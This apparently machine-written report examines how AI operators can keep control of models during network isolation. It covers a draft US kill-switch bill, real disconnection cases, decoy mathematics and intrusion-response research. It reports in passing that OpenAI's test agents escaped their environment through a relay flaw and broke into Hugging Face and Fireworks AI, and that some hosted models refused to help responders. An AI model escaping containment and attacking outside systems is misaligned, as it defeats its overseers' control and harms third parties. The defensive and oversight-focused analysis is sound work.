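Isolation and outbound limits are meant to keep intruders out and prevent the theft of model weights, but an emergency can also come from the model's own behaviour. Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. The sponsors point out in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that companies currently have no such obligation.

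Lieu's office published a draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated July 13. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure as well.

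After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act. The company could ask for the order to be reconsidered within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. The bill covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before.

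The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will be in the party's House leadership. But Donald Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

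It is unclear whether the bill would cover the incident its sponsors cite. Under the draft, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started in a test. A lawyer could reply that the draft defines one kind of testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It may be harder to get around the fact that the rules apply to technology a company offers to others, because Broadband Breakfast notes that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released.

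An operator in a crisis cannot substitute one of the draft's four required abilities for another. Closing the customer port ends users' access, but stopping a task already under way requires a command over the management path or a visit to the machine. An operator that had closed its management port to keep an intruder out might be unable to obey a shutdown order, which could cost it up to $20 million a day.

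Cutting the power would stop the model, but the draft also requires the company to preserve the weights and the records of the system's activity. Some of those records may exist only in memory, and a sudden loss of power would erase them. The company would also have to tell users about the order where practicable and confirm to the department that it had complied. Both steps require working communications, as does receiving the order, but CISA tells operators to assume that they may have none in a conflict.

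An operator can therefore meet a shutdown duty only if the management path still works during isolation. The path needs its own equipment and power, and a login service that doesn't run on the office network. An operator could test it during an isolation exercise by disconnecting everything, as in stage 5, and then trying to pause the model, save its logs and shut it down. If staff can't do that, the operator has no reliable way to stop the model when it is most likely to need one.

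A reliable stop command also gives attackers something to steal. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. He compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s, which had a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. The comparison is imperfect because the draft has the department give orders to the company and doesn't give the department its own switch. Ordinary model servers also already have stop commands.

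O'Grady's concern still applies to how companies would build the switch. If one command stopped a model everywhere, an intruder could use it to cause a nationwide outage, including at hospitals or utilities that relied on the model. Separate commands for each data centre would limit the damage, and requiring two people to approve each command would make a stolen password less useful. Both precautions would also slow down an operator trying to stop a dangerous model.

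## Reported cases of disconnection and what operators lost

Although the agencies that recommend isolation report no trials of it, several organisations have disconnected their own networks during an attack, and others have lost a network through a mistake or an attacker's commands. Few of these organisations run AI services, but many were controlling equipment remotely, as most AI operators do.

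An operator that disconnects on purpose can choose when to do it and put its equipment into a safe state first. If the connection fails unexpectedly, staff may not find out which tools depended on it until those tools stop working.

### The Gemini telescopes and their neighbours

On August 1, 2023, NOIRLab, a US astronomy centre, detected what it called a cyber incident. It isolated the Gemini Observatory's computers by shutting them down. Gemini has one telescope in Hawaii and another in Chile. According to updates from NOIRLab (2023), staff parked the Hawaiian telescope pointing straight up, its safe position. The Chilean telescope was already closed for planned engineering work.

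NOIRLab said that day that its other infrastructure was unaffected. About a week later, as a precaution, it also disconnected the network of its mid-sized telescopes in Chile. Astronomers could no longer remotely operate two of them, Blanco and SOAR, so staff on the mountains made the observations for them.

Other institutions keep telescopes on the same mountains and run them remotely. They lost control of them when NOIRLab cut the network, and NOIRLab's staff had to help put their equipment into a safe state. An AI operator that rents machines in another company's data centre is in a similar position. The host can decide when to disconnect, and its staff may be the only people close enough to do anything afterwards.

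Gemini was closed for about eight weeks. Both its telescopes were collecting data again at the end of September, but outside astronomers still had no remote access, and NOIRLab (2023) reported that Blanco and SOAR were still working in restricted modes. Gemini's helpdesk had also gone offline, and the observatory had cancelled a round of applications for telescope time, according to NOIRLab's *Update for Science Community after Cyber Incident* (2023).

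NOIRLab's updates give no financial cost. Some of the loss fell on people outside the organisation. Smithsonian magazine's *Hackers Target Telescopes, Forcing Them to Pause Operations* quotes Luis Welbanks, an astronomer at Arizona State University, who had no data to show and doubted that a hiring committee would be sympathetic.

NOIRLab says its staff reacted quickly enough to prevent damage to the observatory. It published few details of the intrusion, so outsiders can't check this. The Chilean Gemini telescope lost less than the full eight weeks of observing to the disconnection, because it would have missed some of those nights anyway.

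### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel to the southern and eastern United States. On May 7, 2021, it discovered ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. According to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing held a month after the attack, a criminal group called DarkSide got in through an old remote-access profile that the company had not meant to keep in use. The ransomware encrypted Colonial's IT systems, and the company then disconnected the system that runs the pipeline to stop the intruders from moving into it.

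That also made the pipeline unusable. According to Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response*, the company shut down all of its roughly 5,500 miles of pipeline, which affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply. Drivers panic-bought fuel, many filling stations ran out, and prices rose. Colonial began to restart the pipeline on May 12, five days after the shutdown.

Neither the senators nor Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, described any damage to the pipeline or its controls in their opening statements. Colonial seems to have kept the intruders out of the equipment but lost the use of it, so in the Australian guide's terms it could disconnect but not isolate.

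The disconnection also came too late to prevent data theft. The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said the criminals took nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours before they locked the systems, an average of about 110 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second on outgoing data would have made the same theft take about 22 hours and given staff more time to notice it.

Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, and the Department of Justice recovered 63.7 of them. The ransom was a cost of the attack more than of the shutdown, although Blount said he paid it in the interests of a country that depended on the pipeline.

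### Jaguar Land Rover

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also stopped its own operations. After an attack in late August 2025, it said it had reacted by "proactively shutting down our systems" (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover confirms major disruption and £196M cost from September cyberattack*). *Cyber-Attack Pushes JLR Into £485m Quarterly Loss* (Lidhoo and Thakkar, 2025) reports that the shutdown left JLR's highly automated production lines unable to run. In its results, JLR (2025) says it "initiated" the stoppages, but Paganini reports that the attack also affected systems at the Solihull plant, so some of that plant might have stopped anyway.

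Production halted on September 1 and restarted by October 8, about five weeks later, but output did not return to normal until mid-November. Dealers stayed open throughout, according to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), but some reported being unable to register cars or get parts. JLR's chief executive said the company had prioritized the systems that served clients, retailers and suppliers.

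The published costs measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| £196 million | Extra costs of the incident, July to September | JLR |
| £64 million | Extra costs of the incident, October to December | JLR |
| £1.9 billion | Estimated cost to the British economy | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
| £1.5 billion | A government loan guarantee to help suppliers, which is not a sum spent | British government |

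According to Car Dealer Magazine, JLR's own figures for the cost of the attack total £260 million, which includes the consultants it hired but not its lost sales. JLR (2026) reported that revenue in the last three months of 2025 was 39% lower than a year earlier, and blamed this largely on lower deliveries after the attack. US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models had also reduced revenue, so the attack doesn't account for the whole fall.

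Much of the harm fell on other companies. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the number of affected businesses at around 5,000, according to a news report on Newswav. Transport Topics' *Cyberattack Drives Major Loss at Jaguar Land Rover* reports that JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers much earlier than usual. An AI operator's customers could suffer similarly if they had built products on its model.

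### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook disconnected itself by mistake. During routine maintenance, its engineers issued a command to measure the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. Data Center Dynamics reports that Facebook had a tool for checking such commands, but the tool had a bug.

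An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The company had programmed the sites that house these servers to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet if they seemed unhealthy, and all of them did so when the backbone went down. The DNS servers were still working, but no other computer could find them (Facebook, 2021). An AI operator would take a similar risk if it programmed its model servers to isolate themselves after losing contact with a monitoring system, because one network fault could isolate all of them at once.

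Engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the usual way, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook's out-of-band connection, a separate management path for use when the main network fails, was down as well.

Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres, and Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, says they had trouble getting in. Employees couldn't get into their offices, because the security login also relied on the company's systems. The outage lasted about seven hours.

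No attacker was involved in Facebook's outage, and the company's engineers knew the network well. An AI operator in the same position might have to stop a misbehaving model while its staff were locked out of the building. Most of the evidence for the causes comes from Facebook, and BTW Media points out that the company's account is not an independent investigation.

### Viasat's modems and 5,800 wind turbines

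On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe belonging to customers of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers exploited a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the part of the network reserved for management. From there they sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect.

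The separate management path therefore let the attackers cut customers off. A similar attack on an AI operator might need no malicious program, since the commands to stop a model or replace its weights would be valid. Another company, Skylogic, ran that part of the network for Viasat, so staff at the two companies had to work out together what was happening.

Viasat says it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within days. Over-the-air updates restored some modems. A factory reset would have restored the others, but Viasat found it quicker to replace many of them and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

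Enercon, a German wind turbine maker, was one of the companies affected. It lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines, The Stack reported. The blog post *Viasat Ukraine Case Study* puts their combined capacity at 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running under local control, but staff could not monitor or adjust them remotely. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes them as "offline for several weeks", which apparently refers to the remote connection, not the power supply.

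A turbine can run unattended because it does one job within fixed limits. An AI agent that loses contact with its operator may be partway through a task with much looser limits, such as changing settings on other machines, and it may cause problems if it keeps working.

### The NSA's internal network

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost much of the use of NSANet, its internal network for classified information, in November 2026. Officials blamed maintenance. AI tools had helped researchers exploit serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. The NSA had advised other organisations on October 21 to install the fixes, but when it patched its own systems, some failed to restart.

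The disconnection may have started deliberately. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had taken the network offline temporarily to install an update. They then couldn't bring all of it back online.

Accounts differ on how much failed. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the network as offline, but *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said it was working intermittently. The agency staggered its employees' arrival times so that tens of thousands of people wouldn't log in at once. It later told most staff to stay away, hours after saying they could return as usual. Three days of disruption followed, and most work had resumed by November 20, according to *NSA resumes normal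 operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

The NSA said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational. Officials told reporters that other secure networks could carry urgent intelligence to the president, who was travelling in Asia, and people familiar with the situation expected backup centres around the country to take over some of the work. Two sources later said the outage had not harmed the Middle East intelligence work done at the agency's site in Georgia. These claims come from the agency or from people speaking anonymously, and none of these sources said how much work the backups carried.

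Some observers also doubted the explanation, because the outage came within days of failures at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US air traffic system. Information Age quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, who thought the outage looked like a failed patch. His reading fits the dates and the known flaws in PHP, though an agency that had been attacked might also prefer to say nothing. In the same article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues that AI finds flaws so quickly that organisations now install patches faster than they can test them.

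If he is right, an AI operator's own repairs could cut off its management path when attacks are most likely. It would be safer to patch the main network and the backup at different times, so that one faulty update can't disable both. The staggered arrivals are also relevant to a commercial AI service, because its customers' programs may all try to log in at once when it reconnects.

### AI services

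AI companies have so far reported narrower measures. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Existing users could still log in. Such a limit stops attackers from opening new accounts, but not from using the ones they already have.

OpenAI tightened the security of its test environment after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company says this will slow its research while it repairs the flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The environment's only route to the internet was a relay that downloaded software packages for the tests, and the agents escaped by exploiting a flaw in it. Closing that route would mean preparing every package in advance. OpenAI did not say in its statement how much time it expects to lose.

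According to published accounts of the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and Fireworks revoked credentials. Notion, a Fireworks customer, disconnected itself from the provider. The accounts do not describe either company disconnecting all its customers, or a whole region, to contain the intruder. This is weak evidence that no provider has ever done so, since a provider could also have cut off a region and called it an ordinary outage.

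### What let operators keep control

The cases turned on whether the equipment could work alone and whether anyone could still command it.

| Case | Could it work without the network? | Who could still command it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanco and SOAR telescopes | Yes | Staff on the mountains | Observing continued with restrictions |
| Tenants' telescopes in Chile | Not under their owners' control | The host's staff | Safe state |
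| Colonial Pipeline | No | Not described in the opening statements | No deliveries for about five days |
| JLR's factories | No | Staff on site, without the systems they needed | Production halted for about five weeks and not back to normal until mid-November |
| Facebook | The DNS servers ran, but users couldn't reach them | Engineers who travelled to the data centres | Offline for about seven hours |
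| Enercon's turbines | Yes | Nobody at a distance | Power without remote monitoring for weeks |
| NSANet | Partly | Backup centres and other networks, according to officials | Three days of disruption |

Local staff made the clearest difference at the telescopes, where they kept two observing and made the tenants' equipment safe. JLR had workers in its factories but could not build cars normally, because its production lines needed the computers it had shut down. Facebook's engineers had the skill to repair the network but lost time getting access to it. Staff on site are useful only if they have controls that work locally and permission to use them.

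A person at the telescope can take over an astronomer's observation, but nobody can work out a language model's answers by hand. The closest equivalents to manual operation are for people to take back the task the model was doing, or for the operator to run a smaller model on its own machines, as Hugging Face's responders did when hosted models refused to help. Both options take preparation. A hospital that has relied on a model to sort its referrals for two years may no longer have enough staff who know how to sort them.

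Facebook's management path was separate from the main network but went down with it, while Viasat's worked but an attacker got in through it. Protecting against one failure can increase the risk of the other, because a connection that administrators can use from anywhere is more likely to survive the loss of one building but also gives intruders more places to try. The separate equipment and dedicated workstations that the agencies recommend reduce both risks, but an operator still needs someone near the machines in case the path fails.

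There is less evidence on rehearsal. In its account, Facebook mentions the role of earlier drills in its recovery, as BTW Media notes, but nobody can say how long the outage would have lasted without them. The drills also didn't prevent the loss of the out-of-band connection. NOIRLab and JLR were both still working out how to restart after they had disconnected. On September 23, three weeks into the halt, JLR said it was building the timeline for a phased restart. This doesn't prove that JLR had no plan, because an ongoing investigation can delay any restart, but it shows why the agencies want operators to write and test one beforehand. None of the organisations is known to have followed anything like the agencies' five-stage plan.

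The cases also can't show how often isolation goes badly, because an operator that disconnected smoothly for an afternoon would have attracted little attention.

### The missing comparison

No case shows what would have happened if the operator had stayed connected. If Colonial had left the pipeline running, DarkSide might have reached its controls and caused a much longer shutdown. Or the group might have had no interest in the pumps, since it had already stolen the data and encrypted the files it needed for a ransom. Colonial lost five days of deliveries, but nobody knows how much damage the shutdown prevented, if any.

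At the Senate hearing, someone asked Blount how much worse things would have been if Colonial hadn't paid the ransom. He called it "an unknown we probably don't want to know", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The same uncertainty applies to the shutdown.

NOIRLab's telescopes come closest to allowing a comparison between disconnecting and staying online. NOIRLab left its mid-sized telescopes in Chile connected for about a week after it isolated Gemini, and reported no damage to them. Its telescopes in Arizona were unaffected throughout. But the intruder may never have had access to either site, or may have been waiting, so neither shows what would have happened to Gemini if it had stayed online.

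Costs are just as hard to assign. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's £1.9 billion figure covers both the attack on JLR and the shutdown. JLR would have needed investigators and repairs even if the factories had kept running, but most of the lost production probably came from its decision to stop. Isolation therefore probably accounts for some of the £1.9 billion, but not all of it.

Operators could collect some of the missing evidence by recording the traffic that reaches a link after they cut it. If a program the intruder planted keeps trying to reach an outside server, the intruder was probably still relying on that link, so cutting it probably helped. If nothing arrives, the intruder may have left or set the program to wait.

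## Mathematical models of decoys and of the decision to disconnect

A mathematical model can compare an operator that disconnects with the same operator staying online, which the real cases don't allow. The result depends heavily on assumptions about the chance of an intrusion and how bad each outcome would be. The worked example below follows one AI operator with decoys on its network, and all its numbers are illustrative.

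### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose the operator has 20 real machines and 5 decoys that look alike from outside, and an intruder tries 5 of the 25 at random. There are 53,130 ways to choose 5 machines from 25, and 15,504 of them include no decoy. The intruder therefore has a 29% chance of avoiding every decoy and a 71% chance of setting off an alarm. With $n$ real machines, $m$ decoys and $k$ tries, the formula is:

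$$P(\text{no decoy touched}) = \frac{C(n,k)}{C(n+m,k)}$$

$C(a,b)$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$.

If the intruder recognises and avoids three of the decoys, they are choosing among 20 real machines and 2 decoys, and the chance of an alarm falls to 41%. If intruders recognise three in every five decoys, an operator would need 12 or 13 decoys to bring the chance back to about 71%. In the Rouxii experiments, recognition ranged from 19% to 97% depending on what the attacker knew, so an operator can't assume a fixed rate. The chance of an alarm also depends on the number of tries. An intruder who already knows which machine to attack makes one try and may never touch a decoy.

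### The probability at which to disconnect

Let $p$ be the probability that an intruder is present. Staying connected costs the operator nothing if there is no intruder and $L_{\text{on}}$ if there is, so the expected loss is $pL_{\text{on}}$. Disconnecting costs $C$ in either case, plus a smaller loss $L_{\text{off}}$ if there is an intruder, because they may already have done some damage. The expected loss is then $C + pL_{\text{off}}$. Disconnecting is cheaper when:

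$$p > \frac{C}{L_{\text{on}} - L_{\text{off}}}$$

Suppose disconnecting costs $0.5 million in lost business, and an intruder causes $20 million of damage if the operator stays connected and $5 million if it disconnects. Disconnecting then prevents $15 million of damage if there is an intruder, so the operator should disconnect when the probability of an intrusion is above 0.5 divided by 15, or about 3.3%.

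That calculation leaves out the danger of losing control. Suppose disconnecting also has a 5% chance of leaving staff unable to command the model or the equipment it runs, which would cause $40 million of harm. This adds an expected $2 million to the cost of disconnecting, whether or not there is an intruder, and raises the threshold to 16.7%.

An operator may also have a less disruptive option than disconnecting. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares resetting a system under attack, defending it and waiting. In the special case where attempted intrusions carry no penalty until one succeeds, the best choice is to reset if the penalty for resetting is low, to defend if only the penalty for defending is low, and to wait if both are high.

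### Which alarms justify disconnecting

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an intruder after an alarm. Suppose the operator puts the probability at 1% before any alarm. An ordinary alarm detects 80% of intruders but also goes off in 5% of the periods without one. Over 10,000 periods, it would give 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so the probability of an intruder after an alarm is 80 out of 575, or 14%. That is below the 16.7% threshold, so the operator should stay connected.

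The decoys detect only 41% of intruders. If they give a false alarm in just 0.1% of periods without an intruder, 10,000 periods would produce about 41 true alarms and 9.9 false ones. The probability of an intruder after an alarm would then be 81%, well above the threshold. If the intruder recognised none of the decoys, the figure would be 88%, so recognition makes an alarm only slightly less convincing. Its main effect is to let more intruders through unnoticed. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety, lowering the probability only from 1% to 0.6%.

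The table shows the operator's expected loss per period under three rules, including damage from the intruders each rule misses.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Disconnecting may lose control | Operator keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Never disconnect | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Disconnect after an ordinary alarm | $224,000 | $109,000 |
| Disconnect after a decoy alarm | $151,000 | $141,000 |

When disconnecting could make the operator lose control, disconnecting on ordinary alarms is worse than never disconnecting, because most of those alarms are false. Isolation becomes worthwhile if the operator disconnects only when a decoy is triggered, since an intruder is then probably present. If the operator has a separate management path that survives the disconnection, ordinary alarms become the better trigger, because they catch twice as many intruders as decoys do and a false alarm means only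 some lost business.

The starting probability is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 5% instead of 1%, as it might be in a crisis, an ordinary alarm would raise it to 46% and justify disconnecting. Even a starting probability just above 1.2% would be enough. No operator can tell 1% from 1.2%, so the model can't be relied on to decide whether to disconnect after an ordinary alarm. The decision after a decoy alarm is much less sensitive to the starting probability, because disconnecting would be justified at any value above about 0.05%.

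### Optimal stopping

The example treats disconnection as a single choice, but an operator can also wait for more evidence or take a smaller step first. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) treats the timing of a response as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches an uncertain process and decides when to act. Every 30 seconds, a program counts security alerts and login attempts and updates the estimated probability that an intruder is present. It then either waits or takes the next action on a fixed list. In the tests, the program would first revoke users' certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally close the gateway to everyone, including customers.

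Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is to act whenever the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. When there are several actions to take in order, each has its own threshold, which is at least as high as the one before it. The proof for several actions assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. Closing the gateway therefore requires at least as much evidence as any earlier action, which supports the gradual disconnection that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

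Being able to wait raises the threshold for disconnecting. When the list contains only one action, the defender in Hammar and Stadler's scoring gains 1 point for each step of uninterrupted service and loses 10 for each step with an intruder inside. Waiting one more step is therefore worthwhile until the probability of an intrusion reaches at least 10%. The best threshold is above 10%, partly because the next step may bring alerts that show whether an intruder is inside. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it compares disconnecting now with never disconnecting.

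The researchers learned the thresholds in simulation and tested them on a working copy of a 31-component network. The learned policies stopped nearly all intrusions by three scripted attackers and seldom acted too early, though early action was more common against the two quieter attackers. But each intrusion had a 1% chance of starting at every step, so it would begin after about 50 minutes on average. For a company that expects one intruder a year, the chance per step is about ten thousand times lower, and the same alerts would be far less likely to indicate a real intrusion.

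### An attacker who adapts

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) turned the problem into a game by letting the attacker choose when to start and stop the attack. The attacker saw everything the defender saw, and both sides improved by playing each other repeatedly. The defender had seven actions, the last of which was again to close the gateway.

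The learned strategy limited intrusions to an average of two steps, or about a minute, compared with three steps for Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program. Acting on every alert reduced intrusions to almost nothing, but only because the defender tended to use up all its actions before an attack began, blocking nearly all traffic. The attacker did best when the defender put the probability of an intrusion at around 25%. The researchers attribute this to the defender being very uncertain at that point but not yet likely to use all its actions.

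For safety reasons, the strategy was tested on a copy of a network rather than a real one. This is still an advance, because earlier response systems with proofs of optimality had been evaluated only by analysis or simulation, as Hammar (2024) notes in his thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. A copy can also become outdated, and *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) lists changes in the network as a further difficulty for models of this kind.

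More recently, researchers have used language models to choose the action itself. In tests on logs of published incidents, the system in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) produced recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of leading general-purpose models. It had not yet been tested with security staff. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, describe a program that withholds a proposed action if its consistency with the system's constraints and the predicted results falls below a threshold. The program then seeks feedback, for example by trying the action on a copy of the network. Before disconnecting, an operator with such a program would need to be confident both that an intruder is present and that disconnecting will help.

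### Games with honeypots

The decoy formula assumes that the intruder chooses at random. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024) instead gives each computer its own probability that the attacker will suspect it is a honeypot and skip it. In such a model, unconvincing decoys achieve little, and a real machine gains some protection if it looks like a honeypot.

The attacker may also change tactics in response to the decoys. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a game by Píbil and colleagues in which the defender decides how valuable each honeypot should appear. A decoy that looks worthless attracts no attackers, but if the network seems to have too many valuable machines, the attacker has reason to doubt them all. In a model by Kiekintveld and colleagues, the attacker can probe a machine before attacking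 it, but the probe may give a wrong answer.

Probing by an attacker can help the defender. In *Deception by Design* (2015), an attacker who can't detect honeypots gives up entirely when about half of the systems are honeypots. One who can sometimes detect them carries on, so deterrence takes more honeypots. Yet for some mixtures of real and fake systems, the defender also does better when the attacker has this ability. This is probably because the attacker keeps attacking instead of withdrawing, and the defender gains each time the attacker mistakes a honeypot for a real system. An operator that wants to be left alone may therefore need a different number of decoys from one that wants to catch intruders.

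Two papers from 2025 examine how many honeypots to use and where to put them. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* finds two critical ratios of honeypots to all machines, at which the best strategies for attacker and defender change abruptly. Each honeypot is worth less to the defender above the higher ratio than just below it. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, the defender has a limited number of honeypots and faces several types of attacker. Each type has its own exploits and possible routes through the network, so a position that catches one type may be useless against another.

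These games are only as realistic as their assumptions about how attackers explore. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) argues that most of them oversimplify this exploration, even though deception is meant to defeat it. The exact ratios therefore deserve little confidence, but the general point that extra decoys can bring diminishing returns is more believable.

### The CAGE simulations

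The CAGE challenges are contests in which programs defend simulated networks. CAGE 2 let defenders place decoys, and *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) examines how two entrants used them. CAGE 4 includes both defences from the worked example, since defenders can place decoys and block an attacker's connections to a whole network zone. It also gives the attacker a way to detect decoys.

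As *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains, simulated users work on the CAGE 4 network throughout and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The defenders lose points when these users can't work, including when the defenders themselves have blocked a connection or taken a machine offline to restore it. A program that disconnects everything would therefore score badly.

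Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the scores in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and concluded that they are less informative than they look. They reran the two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got scores close to the published ones, about −191 and −131. But identical copies of a defender could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 simulated attacks, only because the defender makes some choices at random. The top two leaderboard entries were less than five points apart.

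Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored, a penalty missing from the published scoring tables. This penalty accounted for 41% of KEEP's losses and for about 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. In another test, a simple rule for choosing which machines to restore was right 65% of the time by KEEP's own standard, compared with 46% for KEEP, and it recovered more machines. It still scored 333 points worse, and the penalty accounted for nearly all of the difference. A small change in the assumed penalty for an action can therefore reverse a ranking, as it does in the worked example.

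The type of attacker matters even more. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against one that moved faster and concentrated on causing damage. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses in this way, so CAGE results are still weak evidence of what would happen on an operator's network.

### When staff touch the decoys

The 81% figure depends on decoys giving very few false alarms. Suppose the operator has 500 staff, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of opening a decoy by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%, about the same as the ordinary alarm's false-alarm rate. The chance of an intruder after a decoy alarm would then be only 8%, below the 16.7% threshold for disconnecting.

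The operator could wait for the same person to touch a second decoy, which would almost never happen by accident. But the intruder in the example, who recognises three of the five decoys, would touch both of the others only 4% of the time.

*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for insiders. In its model, honest and malicious staff differ in how often they first touch a decoy and how often they return to it. The operator chooses how many decoys to deploy, how long to watch and whether to require one, two or three touches before accusing anyone. More decoys catch malicious insiders sooner but give honest staff more chances to touch one by mistake.

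Waiting for more decoy touches before acting can reduce total costs, but acting on the first touch is better when an undetected insider would do much more harm than a false accusation. Mehrani and colleagues also found that the benefit of waiting can disappear if the operator adds decoys or watches for longer to catch as many malicious insiders as before, because honest staff then also have more opportunities to reach the higher limit.

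An AI operator could respond to one touch of a decoy by suspending the account involved, which is easy to reverse. It could disconnect only after a second touch or another sign of an intrusion.

### When the theft finishes first

The threshold formula also assumes that disconnecting takes effect in time. Let $q$ be the chance that the intruder has already done all the damage before the connection closes. Disconnecting then prevents the $15 million of avoidable damage only with probability $1-q$, and the threshold becomes:

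$$p > \frac{C}{(1-q)(L_{\text{on}} - L_{\text{off}})}$$

With the risk of losing control included, a $q$ of 50% raises the threshold from 16.7% to 33%. A $q$ of 80% raises it to 83%, so even a decoy alarm no longer justifies disconnecting. The operator would probably suffer the outage without preventing the theft. Limits on outbound data slow the theft and so lower $q$.

Some research models leave this problem out. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defender for a small industrial network that controls two water tanks. It used only traffic counts to decide when to reset a computer, a tank's control process or everything. On a working copy of the network, it did nearly as well as a defender trained to see the attacker's every step. But the model assumes that every action takes effect immediately, and Le and Stadler acknowledge that real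 actions take time. They also left out operational safety, which they plan to add. Resetting a tank's controller at the wrong moment could be dangerous.

*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) is more realistic in this respect, because it lets actions take different amounts of time. CAGE 4 also includes delays, and the audit shows how much they can matter. The simulator silently discards any command sent to a defending agent that is still busy with the last one. Rice and colleagues added a supervising program that could overrule KEEP. When they held the supervisor's commands until the agent was free, the score improved by 25 points against the standard attacker and by 173 against the more damaging one. Similarly, a disconnection command from an operator's staff could fail if the equipment was still carrying out an earlier one.

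### An attacker who wants the disconnection

An attacker who wants an outage may set off alarms on purpose. While a thief avoids any decoy they recognise, a saboteur can access it so that the operator's own rule for disconnecting takes the service down.

Suppose such a saboteur can do no other harm, so disconnecting saves nothing and costs an expected $2.5 million. If there is a 1% chance of a thief in any period and a 2% chance of a saboteur who always touches a decoy, the chance that a decoy alarm comes from a thief is only about 16%, just below the threshold. The alarm is still excellent evidence of a break-in, but it is no longer good evidence that disconnecting would help.

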